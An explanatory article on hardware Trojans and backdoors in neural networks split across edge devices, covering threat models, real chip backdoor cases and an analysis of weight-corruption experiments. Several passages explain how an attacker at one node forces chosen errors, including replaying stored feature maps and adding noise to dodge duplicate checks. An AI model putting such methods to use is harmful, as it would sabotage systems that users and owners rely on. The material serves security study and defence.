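# Hardware Trojans and trigger-based attacks on neural networks split across edge devices

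## Splitting a neural network across edge devices, and what a Trojan is

Distributed inference means running one trained neural network on several devices, each of which holds some of the network's layers or part of a layer. The devices are often edge nodes, such as cameras, phones or small computers close to the source of the data. Each node uses results from another node and passes on its own, so a single compromised node can make the whole network's output wrong. A hardware Trojan is one way to compromise a node. It is malicious circuit logic that stays inactive until some condition holds and then changes what the circuit computes.

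### The network as a chain of layers

An image classifier takes in an array of pixel values and puts out one score per class. In between lies a series of layers. Each layer is a function with its own stored numbers, the weights, which training has fixed in advance. Write fᵢ for the i-th layer. The whole network is then

f = fₙ ∘ … ∘ f₂ ∘ f₁

which means: apply f₁ to the image, apply f₂ to the result, and so on to the end. If x₀ is the image, then xᵢ = fᵢ(xᵢ₋₁). The arrays x₁ to xₙ₋₁ are the feature maps. The last array, xₙ, holds the logits, and the network predicts the class with the highest logit. Nothing in this chain goes back to check earlier work. Layer 4 takes whatever x₃ arrives and computes with it.

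A convolutional network, the type most common in the research on these attacks, has two main kinds of layer. A convolutional layer slides small grids of weights, called kernels, across its input and takes a weighted sum at each position. Each kernel produces one channel of the output, and each output number depends only on a small patch of the input. In a fully connected layer, every output number depends on every input number. Between these layers are smaller steps such as pooling, which shrinks a feature map by summarising each small block of it. Convolutional layers do most of the arithmetic and fully connected layers use more of the memory, which affects the choice of device for each layer.

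Large language models are chains too, with transformer blocks in place of convolutions. Their logits are scores for the possible next tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model runs through the whole chain once for each token it generates.

### Why small devices share the work

Neural networks are usually split across devices because one device has too little memory. A microcontroller, the sort of chip inside a sensor or a kitchen appliance, has tens to hundreds of kilobytes of working memory. *Split CNN Inference on Networked Microcontrollers* (Lu, Suresh and colleagues, 2026) explains why even a compact classifier such as MobileNetV2 is too large for one. Compression can shrink the weights enough to fit into flash storage, but the feature maps have to be in working memory during the computation, and often they don't fit. Even a single layer can exceed the available memory. Some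 layers of MobileNetV2 apply a separate 3 × 3 kernel to each of 960 channels, and the kernels of one such layer take about 34 kilobytes (960 × 3 × 3 weights of 4 bytes each), not counting the feature maps.

Language models can also be too large for one device. A model with 70 billion weights needs roughly 140 gigabytes of memory at 16 bits per weight, according to the survey *Network Edge Inference for Large Language Models* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026). A phone cannot hold that, and neither can a data-centre processor with 80 gigabytes.

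Sending the data to a cloud server would solve the memory problem, but it adds delay, depends on a working connection, and gives private data to a third party. These drawbacks have led to interest in pooling nearby devices instead.

### Ways to divide a network

The simplest way to split a network is between layers. Node 1 computes f₁ and sends x₁ to node 2, which computes f₂, and so on. This speeds up the processing of a stream of images, because node 1 can start on the second image while node 2 works on the first, but a single image gains no speed because it still passes through every layer in turn. *Communication-Aware Model Distributed Inference via Latent Representation Compression* (Gholami, Davarakis and colleagues, 2026) shows that the chain can keep up with R inputs per second only if each node spends at most 1/R seconds per input on its layers and each link at most 1/R seconds on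 its transfer. With L equal parts and fast enough links, the chain handles L times as many inputs per second as one device would.

Links between edge nodes are often slow, so Gholami and colleagues compress the feature maps sent between them, for instance by sending only the largest values and setting the rest to zero. An uncompromised node may therefore send slightly different values from those it computed. In one image classifier split into three parts, accuracy collapsed once the nodes sent less than about a tenth of each feature map.

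The other way to split a network is to cut through a layer. Suppose a fully connected layer computes y = Wx. Node A can hold the rows of W that produce the first half of y, and node B the remaining rows. Both nodes need all of x, and their outputs must be combined before the next layer can start. Convolutional layers are usually split by output channel or by the height and width of the feature map. *Cooperative Inference with Interleaved Operator Partitioning for CNNs* (2024) identifies combining the outputs as a source of delay. It proposes splitting one layer by output channel and the next by input channel, so that a node can continue with the channels it already has. Earlier systems used simpler cuts, with MoDNN splitting the feature map along one dimension and DeepThings splitting it into a grid (*FlexPie*, 2025). Lu and colleagues divide layers down to single output values, so that no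 microcontroller stores a complete layer. They ran MobileNetV2 this way on up to eight microcontrollers.

Slicing can speed up a single input because all the nodes work on it at once, but they must exchange data at every layer. For transformers, *Profiling-Driven Adaptive Distributed Transformer Inference on Embedded Edge Deployment* (2026) cites an earlier finding that six devices needed links of at least 1,000 megabits per second before slicing beat a single device. Links that fast are hard to achieve with cheap hardware on a wireless network.

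In vertical collaboration, a weak device shares the network with a stronger machine. Neurosurgeon, an early system of this kind, looks for one cutting point, keeps the layers before it on the device and sends the rest to the cloud; Edgent does something similar with a nearby edge server (*Robust DNN Partitioning and Resource Allocation Under Uncertain Inference Time*, 2025). In horizontal collaboration, the nodes are peers and work without a central server or cloud. *SHEATH* (Asif, Kazmi and colleagues, 2024), which presents a defence for such networks, notes that the group picks nodes according to availability, so it will include some that nobody has reason to trust.

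The distinction is less clear in real set-ups. The microcontrollers of Lu and colleagues are peers, but a coordinator, which may itself be a microcontroller, routes the feature maps among them. The test bed in *Where to Split?* (2026) connects two Raspberry Pi computers to a server with a powerful graphics card.

### What people split across devices in 2025 and 2026

Much of the recent work concerns language models in homes and offices. *Prima.cpp* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) ran a 70-billion-weight model on four ordinary home devices over Wi-Fi, at 674 milliseconds per token. The devices form a ring, and the computation for each token goes around it several times, with every device computing a few layers each time. The device that receives the user's prompt also produces the final output.

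*Voltron* (Cho, Kim and colleagues, 2026) splits a neural network across phones and a tablet, with older phones standing in for smartwatches and car electronics. The system either slices each layer across devices or assigns the whole layer to one device, and it revises the plan when the wireless signal weakens. Together, the devices could run a bigger model, which raised the average score on four benchmarks from 62% for a 4-billion-weight model on one phone to 73% for a 12-billion-weight model from the same family.

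At the expensive end, Apple's *Explore distributed inference and training with MLX* (2026) shows Kimi 2.6, a model with a trillion weights, running on four Mac desktops. By default, the software splits every layer across all four machines. *1.5 TB of VRAM on Mac Studio* (Geerling, 2025) tests a comparable stack that costs just under $40,000, so "edge" here means only that the machines sit on a desk rather than in a data centre.

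Standards bodies are also preparing for split networks. Release 19 of the mobile-network standards lets a device with useful data but little computing power run the first few layers and send the intermediate result directly to another device, as Taksande, Kiran and colleagues (2025) report in *AI/ML in 3GPP 5G Advanced*. In 2026, MPEG, the group that developed many video formats, issued a committee draft for compressing feature maps sent from an edge device to a cloud server.

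It is less clear how far any of this has reached everyday products. The phone assistants that Chen and colleagues describe run a small model on one device or pass heavier requests to a cloud, and neither is horizontal collaboration. Apart from software for enthusiasts, splitting a neural network among small peer devices still seems to be mostly confined to laboratories.

### A digit classifier on five nodes

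The running example is LeNet, a small, classic network for recognising handwritten digits. In *How Secure is Distributed Convolutional Neural Network on IoT Edge Devices?*, Mohammed, Odetola and Hasan (2020) spread it over a group of Raspberry Pi 3 boards, each with a 1.2 GHz processor and one gigabyte of memory. Their LeNet has three convolutional layers and two fully connected ones. The pooling steps have no weights and can run on the same board as the convolution before them. Mohammed and colleagues divided the network according to each board's capability. The version below follows Asif and colleagues in giving each node exactly one layer.

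| Node | Status | Receives | Holds | Sends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | trusted | the image, x₀ | convolutional layer 1 | feature map x₁ |
| 2 | untrusted | x₁ | convolutional layer 2 | feature map x₂ |
| 3 | untrusted | x₂ | convolutional layer 3 | feature map x₃ |
| 4 | untrusted | x₃ | fully connected layer 1 | feature map x₄ |
| 5 | trusted | x₄ | fully connected layer 2 | ten logits, one per digit |

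Node 3 stores only the weights of its own layer. It has no copy of the other four layers and no access to the image or the logits. Its input is an array of numbers, with no information about what they represent. Some researchers have treated this limited access as a protection in itself.

Asif and colleagues call a node trusted if it carries out its share of the computation correctly, even though it may inspect the data. An untrusted node may do its share correctly too, but nobody knows whether it does. They also assume secure connections between nodes, so any tampering happens inside a node. Mohammed and colleagues place their attacker at node 3 and note that the nodes may come from different vendors, with different hardware and software. Trusting the two ends is reasonable when the camera's owner is also the one who wants the answer, as in the home ring of Li and colleagues, where one device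 handles both input and output.

### Trojans, backdoors, faults and break-ins

A hardware Trojan has two parts. The trigger is the condition that activates it, which might be a count of inputs, a rare value inside the chip or a mark in the image. The payload is the change it then makes to the computation. In the LeNet example, a Trojan in node 3 replaces f₃ with another function g₃:

- g₃(x₂) = f₃(x₂) while the trigger is off
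- g₃(x₂) = p(x₂) while the trigger is on

Here p is whatever the payload computes. Nodes 4 and 5 work correctly in both cases, but in the second they receive a wrong x₃, which may give a wrong digit the highest logit, as the attacker intends. While the trigger is off, the five nodes together compute exactly the same function as a clean network.

The extra logic could be in an accelerator, which is a chip or circuit built to run neural networks efficiently. It could also be in an FPGA, a chip whose circuit is configured after manufacture by loading a file called the bitstream. An attacker can add the logic to an FPGA by altering the bitstream or one of the ready-made circuit blocks that go into it, without needing a chip factory.

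"Backdoor" is the broader term for hidden behaviour, in a model or a system, that appears only when a trigger is present, whether or not it involves circuits. The best-known kind comes from training data. An attacker adds a small pattern to some training images and labels all of them with one chosen class. The trained network handles ordinary images well but assigns any image with the pattern to that class. Jin, Wen and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey of Trojan Attacks and Defenses to Deep Neural Networks*, use "Trojan" and "backdoor" almost interchangeably and count hardware as one of five routes of attack, alongside the training data, the model, single neurons and the software libraries.

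A backdoor from training is in the network's weights, and every node computes exactly what those weights prescribe. A hardware Trojan is in the circuit instead, so a node can compute something else even when its stored weights are exactly the ones the owner supplied.

An accidental fault, such as a worn-out memory cell or a bit flipped by stray radiation, can produce the same wrong feature map as a Trojan's payload. The difference is that a Trojan's designer chooses its trigger, and picks one that ordinary inputs rarely or never meet. A random bit flip has no chosen trigger, and a permanent defect will usually affect ordinary inputs too. An observer could not tell a fault from a Trojan after one wrong answer. If the fault were a permanent defect in a rarely used part of the chip, it would be hard to tell even after many.

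A software break-in differs from a hardware Trojan in how the attacker gets in and how long the damage lasts. The ordinary computer Trojan, as Jin and colleagues describe it, arrives in an email attachment or inside another program, is controlled by a second program on the attacker's machine, and mainly steals information. It infects a device that was sound when bought, and reinstalling the software will normally remove it. Malicious logic in finished silicon survives any reinstallation, though loading a clean bitstream would clear malicious logic from an FPGA. A hardware Trojan also doesn't need a connection to the attacker when it fires.

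Published experiments do not always follow this distinction. Mohammed and colleagues describe trigger and payload circuits, but they allow the trigger to be software, and the attacking node in their tests was an ordinary Raspberry Pi with an unaltered chip that overwrote the weights of its own layer. Their measurements show how a corrupted layer affects the digits output at node 5, regardless of how the attacker got into the node. They do not show whether a circuit could do the same unnoticed.

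## What an attacker at one node can see and change

Security researchers usually describe an attacker's knowledge of a model as white-box (everything about the model), black-box (nothing about its inside) or grey-box (part of it, such as one layer with its inputs and outputs). These terms are too coarse for a split network. An attacker in node 3 of the LeNet example can change numbers without knowing what they stand for, so it is clearer to list what the attacker can read and what the attacker can write separately.

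### Rights to read and rights to write

Five parts of the system matter:

- Weights. Reading means knowing a layer's stored numbers, and writing means replacing them.
- Feature maps. Reading means seeing the arrays that enter or leave a layer. Writing means deciding which array the next node receives.
- Circuit. Reading means knowing how the chip or FPGA design works. Writing means adding or altering logic.
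- Labels. Reading means knowing the correct class of an input and which class each logit stands for. Writing means changing the labels in the training data, which is possible only before or during training.
- Final output. Reading means seeing the logits or the predicted class. Writing means changing them before the user gets them.

Some of these rights imply others. An attacker who has x₂ and the weights of layer 3 can calculate x₃. An attacker who can write the circuit can make it output any array, whatever the stored weights are. Writing the weights gives less freedom than writing the feature map, because new weights W′ produce W′x for every input x until someone changes them again, while an attacker who writes the feature map can choose any array for each image. If two nodes share a layer, each may read all of x but write only its own half of the output.

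### Levels of access in published attacks

The attacker with the widest access is the hardware vendor in *HAMLOCK* (Amgain, Lobo and colleagues, 2025), who receives the complete model, adjusts a few weights and adds circuits that change the logits when the image contains a certain mark. Mohammed and colleagues give their attacker access to only one layer. In *FeSHI* (Odetola, Khalid and colleagues, 2021), a third party builds the circuits for some middle layers while the owner keeps the first and last.

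Other attackers know less. The noise attack in *Security Analysis of Capsule Network Inference using Horizontal Collaboration* (2021) needs only the layer assigned to the attacker and adds random numbers to that layer's output. *Noise-Aware Misclassification Attack Detection in Collaborative DNN Inference* (Yousefi and Debroy, 2026) puts the attacker on the link between a device and an edge server. In *FINN-Tro* (Ahmed, Karki and Jungeblut, 2026), the attacker has neither the model nor the training data and tampers with the compiler, the software that turns a trained network into a circuit for an FPGA.

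| Level of access | Weights | Feature maps | Circuit | Labels | Final output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole model and hardware (Amgain and colleagues) | read, write | read, write | read, write | read | read, write |
| One layer with its inputs and outputs (Mohammed and colleagues) | read, write: own layer | read own input and output, write own output | not needed | none | none |
| Circuit design for some middle layers (Odetola and colleagues) | read: own layers | read samples, write own output | read, write: own part | none | none |
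| Feature maps only (noise attack on capsule networks) | not needed | write own output | not needed | none | none |
| Network link only (Yousefi and Debroy) | none | read, write in transit | none | none | none |
| Compiler only, without the model (Ahmed and colleagues) | none | not needed | read, write | none | write |

These levels cannot be ranked from weakest to strongest, because the compiler attacker knows less about the model than the attacker in node 3 but can write the logits directly, which the attacker in node 3 cannot. In the compiler row, the model is hidden from the attacker personally but not from the attacker's code, because the altered compiler processes the user's model when the user compiles it.

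### Does splitting protect a network?

Mohammed and colleagues report that a distributed network is "traditionally considered more secure", and Odetola and colleagues cite the same view. The argument runs:

1. An effective attack needs access to the whole model.
2. Splitting the model denies any one attacker that access.
3. So splitting protects the model.

The early attacks made the opening premise reasonable. Odetola and colleagues compared seven earlier hardware Trojans for neural networks and found that all of them assumed the attacker knew the full architecture and the network ran on a single device. The design in *Hardware Trojan Attacks on Neural Networks* (2018) shows why. Its trigger responds to the internal values that one chosen image produces at one chosen layer. The attacker has to run the image through all the earlier layers to calculate those values in advance, and needs the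 later layers to find out which class a payload will produce.

Much depends on what "effective" means, though. Causing some error takes almost no knowledge. Suppose node 3 ignores x₂ and always sends the same array. Nodes 4 and 5 then always produce the same digit, and if the ten digits are equally common, the network is right one time in ten. Random arrays do no better. Let q_c be the probability that the network answers c. If node 3's output does not depend on the image, neither does the answer, and the accuracy is

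Σ q_c × 1/10 = 1/10

whatever weights nodes 4 and 5 hold. An attacker who knows nothing about the model can therefore reduce it to guessing. Mohammed and colleagues got roughly this result by overwriting the weights of a single layer. The attacker does have to destroy the information in the feature map, since a mild disturbance may not be enough. In the capsule-network experiments, random noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 on selected values had little effect on accuracy when the attackers added it in the first three layers.

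Causing a chosen error is harder, but it mainly requires being able to write to the right place. Ahmed and colleagues forced their networks to answer "class 3" by adding a large constant to one logit, without having seen the model. But an attacker who doesn't know the labels can choose only a position in the list of logits. Position 3 is the digit 3 in a network for digits, but it could be a cat or a stop sign in an unknown network.

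Splitting the network protects best against the most ambitious attack, which causes a chosen error on chosen inputs and leaves behaviour on everything else normal. Amgain and colleagues first trained an ordinary poisoned network and looked for a single neuron that would signal the mark in the image. They found none whose values clearly separated marked images from clean ones, so they had to alter weights to create one. Their attack then needs access to both the layer that registers the mark and the logits. If nodes 1 and 5 are trustworthy, an attacker confined to one of the middle nodes cannot write the logits, so splitting protects against this attack.

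Splitting a model limits which weights each node stores, but an attacker can often get the rest elsewhere. Anyone can download trained weights for MobileNetV2 and many language models, so an attacker with one layer may be able to identify the others, unless the owner has retrained them. Yousefi and Debroy cite earlier work in which an attacker could distinguish between models, and between cutting points, using only feature maps. Owners also share some information deliberately. In the arrangement Odetola and colleagues describe, the circuit designer receives sample feature maps and their correct outputs to check that the finished circuit works.

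An attacker at one node may also be able to recover the input image. *How Breakable Is Privacy* (2025) describes attacks that reconstruct the input from the feature maps a device sends to the cloud. *Prompt Inference Attack on Distributed Large Language Model Inference Frameworks* (2025) raises the same concern about language models, whose intermediate values may expose the user's prompt. Reconstruction generally gets harder in later layers, which have discarded more detail, so an attacker at node 2 would learn more about the image than one at node 4.

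Even if both premises were true, the conclusion would not quite follow, because although splitting limits what one malicious node can do, it also creates more places to attack. If each of the three untrusted nodes has an independent 2% chance of being malicious, the chance that at least one is malicious is 1 − 0.98³, or about 5.9%. An owner who could run the whole network on one trusted device would avoid that risk.

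### A middle node that knows neither the image nor the classes

Imagine that the attacker in node 3 does not even know that the network reads digits. The attacker can still keep copies of the arrays that pass through. Suppose image a passes through the network on Monday and node 3 stores its output, x₃(a). On Tuesday image b arrives, and node 3 sends the stored array instead of the correct one. The logits are then

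f₅(f₄(x₃(a)))

which are exactly Monday's logits. The network gives the answer for a, with the same confidence as on Monday, and nodes 4 and 5 have made no mistake. The stored array is also a genuine feature map, so a check for unusual values would find nothing wrong with it.

The attacker doesn't know what Monday's answer was, but for some purposes that hardly matters. In a camera network that looks for people in a warehouse, for example, an attacker who knows that the building is empty at three in the morning doesn't need the labels. The attacker can store a feature map from that hour and have the node send it again during a burglary. Similarly, an attacker who can once hold up a card with a 7 in front of the digit camera gets a feature map that produces a 7 on demand. This also removes the difficulty that the 2018 design faced, because the earlier nodes calculate the internal values for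 the attacker's image.

Limited storage would not stop an attacker from saving a layer's output. In Odetola and colleagues' LeNet, the first fully connected layer outputs 84 numbers, so an attacker in node 4 could store one output in 336 bytes at 4 bytes per number. Convolutional layers output more numbers, but the attacker would need to store only one array.

Numbering or encrypting the messages between nodes would not help. Those measures stop an outsider from resending an old message, but node 3 is the legitimate sender and puts old contents into a new message. The next node could look for exact duplicates, but the attacker could avoid detection by adding a little noise to each copy. Later layers tolerate a good deal of noise. Yousefi and Debroy added bursts of noise, at the level they call severe, to 30% of the feature maps at layer 20 of VGG19, a larger image classifier, and its overall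 accuracy fell by only 0.57 percentage points.

Nobody appears to have published a test of replay by a malicious node in a horizontally split network, so its practical limits are unclear. An old warehouse image could contradict other evidence, such as a clock in the picture or a second camera. In principle, though, a node that computes only its own layer can still cause a chosen error if its attacker knows something about the world outside the network.

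### Who could hold each position

The owner of a device can most easily become the attacker in the middle. Mohammed and colleagues assume that some of the devices in the group belong to someone with malicious intentions. The owner can read and change the layer's weights and output through ordinary software. Almost no owner can alter a finished chip, but if the device contains an FPGA, the owner may be able to load a different bitstream.

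A company that designs a circuit block has different access. In the scenario of Odetola and colleagues, it receives some of the layers and returns a finished bitstream, which the project owner combines with the trusted parts. The designer does not need to touch the device after delivery. The owner will find it hard to check the bitstream because, as Amgain and colleagues point out, FPGA bitstreams are typically encrypted and protected against reverse engineering.

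Compiler suppliers can reach many customers at once. Ahmed and colleagues say an attacker could be a rogue employee on the development team or an outsider who gains control of any part of the compiler's software environment. Neither would know which networks customers will later compile, or which node of a split network will run the resulting circuit.

A chip foundry manufactures the silicon from a layout file that the design company sends. *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (Dorschel, Walendy et al., 2026) examines what an attacker could do at this stage by swapping one standard cell, a ready-made logic element from the foundry's library, for another. The attacker could be a single employee with access to the files, or someone who intercepts them on the way. In electron-microscope images of chips from four manufacturing generations, the researchers found cells with opposite functions,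 such as a buffer and an inverter, that looked identical or nearly so. They left out more drastic changes because a fully malicious foundry could do almost anything, leaving no practical defence. Customers often load the weights only when the device runs, so a foundry may have complete control over the circuit without ever reading the model.

These positions further weaken the case for splitting. Nodes 2, 3 and 4 may have three different owners and still contain the same chip, or circuits from the same compiler. The 2% risks in the earlier calculation are then no longer independent, because one malicious supplier could compromise all three nodes. It could also compromise the "trusted" nodes 1 and 5, since even an honest owner may have bought that supplier's chips.

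### Backdoors found or alleged in real chips

The best-known case is the ProASIC3, a Microsemi FPGA with military customers. In 2012, Sergei Skorobogatov of the University of Cambridge and Christopher Woods of Quo Vadis Labs announced that they had extracted a secret key from it. The key let them disable the chip's security, read its configuration and reprogram it. In *Silicon scanning reveals hidden*, Skorobogatov and Woods wrote that, to their knowledge, this was the first documented backdoor in a real-world chip.

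Microsemi replied that it could neither confirm nor deny the claims, according to Scientific American's *A Hacker-Ready Chip*. Computerwoche reported a subsequent dispute over the passcode that customers could set for extra protection. The researchers objected that Microsemi did not tell customers they also had to program a special fuse, and said their method recovered the passcode within hours anyway. According to Skorobogatov's *Latest news on my Hardware Security Research*, Microsemi later confirmed that the way in was a factory test interface.

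Press reports blamed China, but Skorobogatov denies that the researchers ever did. *Backdoor Found (Maybe) in Chinese-Made Military Silicon Chips* (Schneier, 2012) reprints a passage in which the researchers describe an American chip "manufactured in China" and a backdoor "inserted by the manufacturer", so the misreading is understandable. The access route was real, but nobody has shown that anyone meant it for sabotage. It is not a hardware Trojan as defined here, because it has no payload that changes a computation, but it could let someone load a bitstream that contains a Trojan.

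A more recent case involves the contactless cards that open hotel and office doors. In 2024 the security company Quarkslab reported a hardware backdoor in the FM11RF08S, a card chip that Shanghai Fudan Microelectronics released in 2020. Anyone who knows the backdoor key can recover the keys that users have set. Security Boulevard's *Backdoor in RFID Cards for Offices, Hotels Can Lead to Instant Cloning* (2024) reports that the researchers found a second key that works on the previous generation and on older cards from the European makers NXP and Infineon. It remains unclear who put the keys there and why.

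The most prominent allegation about an AI chip has much less evidence behind it. On July 31, 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain "backdoor safety risks" in the H20, a processor made for the Chinese market. Nvidia denied that its chips contain anything that would allow remote access or control (Fortune, 2025), and its security chief, David Reber Jr., repeated the denial in a blog post that PC Gamer covered. The regulator's statement, which heise online translated in *"Sophisticated" backdoors*, cites American lawmakers' demands for tracking functions and unnamed experts who consider tracking and remote shutdown technically mature, but it describes no specific circuit or test. The alleged functions would also locate a chip or switch it off rather than make a neural network misclassify.

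Reports from late 2026 cover other weaknesses. Osborne (2026), in *AI's hidden attack surface*, describes how University of Toronto researchers cut a model's accuracy from 80% to 0.1% by flipping one bit in a graphics card's memory. Flipping a bit from outside is a way of deliberately causing a fault, not a Trojan. Osborne also discusses firmware bypasses and counterfeit chips. Lyngaas (2026), in *AI hardware can be hacked so chatbots provide dangerous answers, research shows*, reports on a research demonstration.

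As of early December 2026, no one had publicly confirmed a hardware Trojan in a deployed AI accelerator. Amgain and colleagues, who consider the threat practical, acknowledged in 2025 that incidents with such chips had not been widely observed. The lack of confirmed cases is only weak evidence that no such Trojans exist. A well-made Trojan would stay inactive during ordinary use. The detailed inspection that Dorschel and colleagues describe usually destroys the chip, so a customer can examine a few samples but not the chips that go into the product.

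## Corrupting the weights of a single layer

An attacker who controls one node can change the weights of that node's layer. Mohammed and colleagues tested this in 2020, in what seems to be the first study of Trojans in a neural network split across devices. They wanted to know how much damage such an attacker can do, and whether the damage depends on which layer the node holds.

They used their Raspberry Pi boards to run the LeNet from the running example and AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier with five convolutional and three fully connected layers. The boards sent feature maps to one another over Ethernet. In each test, only one layer had corrupted weights.

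### Five changes to the weights

- Scaling multiplies every weight in the layer by the same number: 0.6, 0.8, 1.2 or 1.4.
- Random scaling multiplies each weight by its own random number.
- A sign flip turns every positive weight negative and every negative weight positive.
- Swapping exchanges the positions of the largest and smallest weights, once per channel in a convolutional layer and only once in a fully connected layer.
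- Redrawing replaces all the weights with random numbers that have the same mean and variance as the originals.

The table gives the accuracy in percent for all five layers of LeNet and for five of AlexNet's eight.

| Corrupted layer | × 0.6 | × 1.4 | Random scaling | Swap | Sign flip | Redrawn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, convolutional 1 | 97.9 | 98.8 | 89.6 | 87.4 | 31.3 | 4.6 |
| LeNet, convolutional 2 | 99.6 | 100 | 97.3 | 68.6 | 13.4 | 12.6 |
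| LeNet, convolutional 3 | 100 | 100 | 97.3 | 50.3 | 0 | 9.8 |
| LeNet, fully connected 1 | 100 | 100 | 99.9 | 99.9 | 0 | 2.4 |
| LeNet, fully connected 2 | 100 | 100 | 98.8 | 100 | 0 | 11.6 |
| AlexNet, convolutional 1 | 84.8 | 88.1 | 48.3 | 71.5 | 36.8 | 12.9 |
| AlexNet, convolutional 2 | 92.5 | 92.8 | 66.4 | 38.5 | 12.4 | 9.0 |
| AlexNet, convolutional 4 | 98.3 | 99.6 | 81.4 | 10.9 | 10.9 | 11.8 |
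| AlexNet, fully connected 1 | 98.4 | 99.5 | 92.9 | 100 | 18.0 | 11.8 |
| AlexNet, fully connected 3 | 99.8 | 99.9 | 92.3 | 99.6 | 0 | 14.0 |

Only redrawing the weights worked on every layer, leaving neither network above 16%. Scaling did the least damage, and LeNet stayed above 97% whichever layer the attacker scaled. The effect of the other changes depended on the layer, with random scaling doing the most damage in early layers and sign flips in the last.

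### Why scaling does little and redrawing does a lot

A very small network reproduces most of this pattern. In many networks, each layer ends with a step called ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Layers also add constants, called biases, to their weighted sums.

Suppose node A receives x = (3, 1) and computes two sums, 2x₁ − x₂ = 5 and −x₁ + 2x₂ = −1, which ReLU turns into (5, 0). Node B uses the first number as the score for the digit 7, and the second number plus a bias of 3.5 as the score for the digit 1. The scores are 5 and 3.5, so the answer is 7. An attacker in node A now changes the four weights.

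| Node A's weights | Output after ReLU | Score for 7 | Score for 1 | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, −1 and −1, 2 (original) | (5, 0) | 5 | 3.5 | 7 |
| all × 1.4 | (7, 0) | 7 | 3.5 | 7 |
| all × 0.6 | (3, 0) | 3 | 3.5 | 1 |
| all signs flipped | (0, 1) | 0 | 4.5 | 1 |
| −1, 2 and 2, −1 (rearranged) | (0, 5) | 0 | 8.5 | 1 |

Scaling by a positive number c passes straight through ReLU, because ReLU(cz) = c × ReLU(z). If there were no biases, every logit would end up c times as large and the ranking would stay the same. The biases don't grow with the rest, however. Since

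cWx + b = c(Wx + b/c)

multiplying one layer's weights by c has the same effect on the final ranking as dividing all the biases from that layer onwards by c. An early layer has more biases after it, which fits the lower accuracies at the top of each network. The formula also explains why 0.6 usually did more harm than 1.4. Dividing by 0.6 makes the biases 67% larger, while dividing by 1.4 makes them only 29% smaller.

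This reasoning is exact only for networks built from ReLU and similar steps. The original LeNet used an S-shaped function, and Mohammed and colleagues do not specify which function their version uses. AlexNet uses ReLU, but its original design also has a normalisation step after each of the first two convolutional layers, and a scale factor doesn't pass through that step unchanged. This may partly explain why those two layers lost the most.

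Random scaling is harder to interpret because the paper describes the random numbers as "Gaussian distributed between 0 and 1", which leaves unclear whether some were negative. If half had been negative, the scaled weights would have had almost no relation to the originals, and the results should have resembled those for redrawing. LeNet kept at least 89.6% accuracy, so the numbers were probably all positive. In that case, each weight keeps its sign, and many of the errors average out when the layer sums many products.

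A sign flip in the last layer turns each logit z into −z, apart from the bias. The network still has the information it needs to recognise the digit, but it ranks the classes in reverse order, so accuracy falls to 0% rather than the 10% that guessing would give. In the first layer, a sign flip reverses which values ReLU blocks, so a kernel that responded to dark-to-light edges now responds to light-to-dark ones. A pen stroke has both kinds of edge, which is probably why about a third of the answers were still correct.

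The effect of swapping seems to depend on how many weights are in each kernel, a small grid of weights. If Mohammed and colleagues swapped one pair per kernel, they changed 2 of 121 weights in each kernel of AlexNet's first layer, 2 of 25 in the second and 2 of 9 in the next three. Accuracy was 71.5% when they attacked the first layer, 38.5% for the second, 34.3% for the third and 10.9% for the fourth. It was 64.4% for the fifth, which breaks the pattern and which the paper treats as an outlier. Swapping a single pair among the thousands or millions of weights in a fully connected layer has almost no effect.

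Redrawing the weights is so destructive because it keeps their mean and variance but loses the value that training gave each one. The last row of the example has exactly the same mean and variance as the original weights but gives the opposite answer.

In *Are All Layers Created Equal?*, Zhang, Bengio and Singer (2019) provide independent evidence. They trained a simple fully connected network on handwritten digits, then replaced one layer's weights with new random ones drawn from the same distribution as the initial weights. Accuracy fell to chance, whichever layer they chose. When they instead reset a layer to its own initial weights, accuracy fell only slightly for every layer except the first. Both sets of random weights came from the same distribution, but the other layers had been trained alongside only the initial set.

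Zhang and colleagues found an exception in residual networks, where redrawing the weights of many blocks at random did little harm to accuracy. These blocks add their result to a copy of their input, so most of the information gets past them even if their weights are random. An attacker in a node that holds such a block might therefore achieve little by corrupting the weights alone, but could also corrupt the copied input, which passes through the same node.

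### How far to trust the figures

Mohammed and colleagues' AlexNet results look wrong at first. They report almost 100% accuracy for mild changes and around 12% for redrawn weights, without explaining either number. They say that the network recognises ImageNet images, and the standard ImageNet task has 1,000 classes. On that task, Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025), in *GPUHammer*, measured an ordinary AlexNet at 56.66% accuracy, and at 0.10% after corrupting it, which is what guessing among 1,000 classes would give.

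The scaling times reported by Mohammed and colleagues indicate that their AlexNet almost certainly had about ten classes, so 12% accuracy is close to guessing. Scaling took 981 seconds for the first fully connected layer and 434 seconds for the second. In the standard design, these layers have about 37.7 million and 16.8 million weights, so each weight took about 26 microseconds. The last layer has 4,096 weights per class, so scaling it should have taken about 106 seconds with 1,000 classes and about 1.1 seconds with ten, which is close to the measured 0.95 seconds.

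The reason for the near-perfect baseline is less clear, because the paper gives no accuracy for either network before the attack. LeNet normally gets about 1% of handwritten digits wrong, so a score of exactly 100% with altered weights is suspicious. Perhaps the tests used only images that the clean network had classified correctly, or counted agreement with the clean network's answers. Either way, the figures would show the share of answers the attack left unchanged, which is still useful for comparing layers.

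Each figure also seems to come from a single test, with no indication of how much the results vary. This matters most for redrawing, where the result depends on the random numbers drawn. A network with a redrawn layer can still classify most images of a digit as the same wrong digit, so one draw might give 2% and another 20%. The difference between 2.4% and 12.6% in LeNet is therefore not evidence that one layer is more vulnerable than another.

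These times show that the attack is feasible on a cheap device, but they don't show how fast it could run. Redrawing the weights took between 3 milliseconds and 0.4 seconds for LeNet's layers, and just over three and a half minutes for AlexNet's largest. One multiplication took 26 microseconds, or about 31,000 clock cycles at 1.2 GHz, which suggests that the software was slow, not that the hardware had reached its limit. The attacker can also redraw the weights in advance. Mohammed and colleagues keep the corrupted weights in a spare area of memory and switch to them when the trigger fires. A second copy of AlexNet's largest layer would take about 151 megabytes at 4 bytes per weight, which fits on a board with one gigabyte of memory.

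The paper describes this trigger but doesn't measure it. The accuracies apply while the change is active, and the paper reports no firing rate, no accuracy for a node with a dormant Trojan and no attempt at detection. It calls redrawing the weights very stealthy against a defender who monitors their statistics. But an owner who kept the original weights could compare them with the node's stored weights, and would notice any of the five changes unless the node misreported them.

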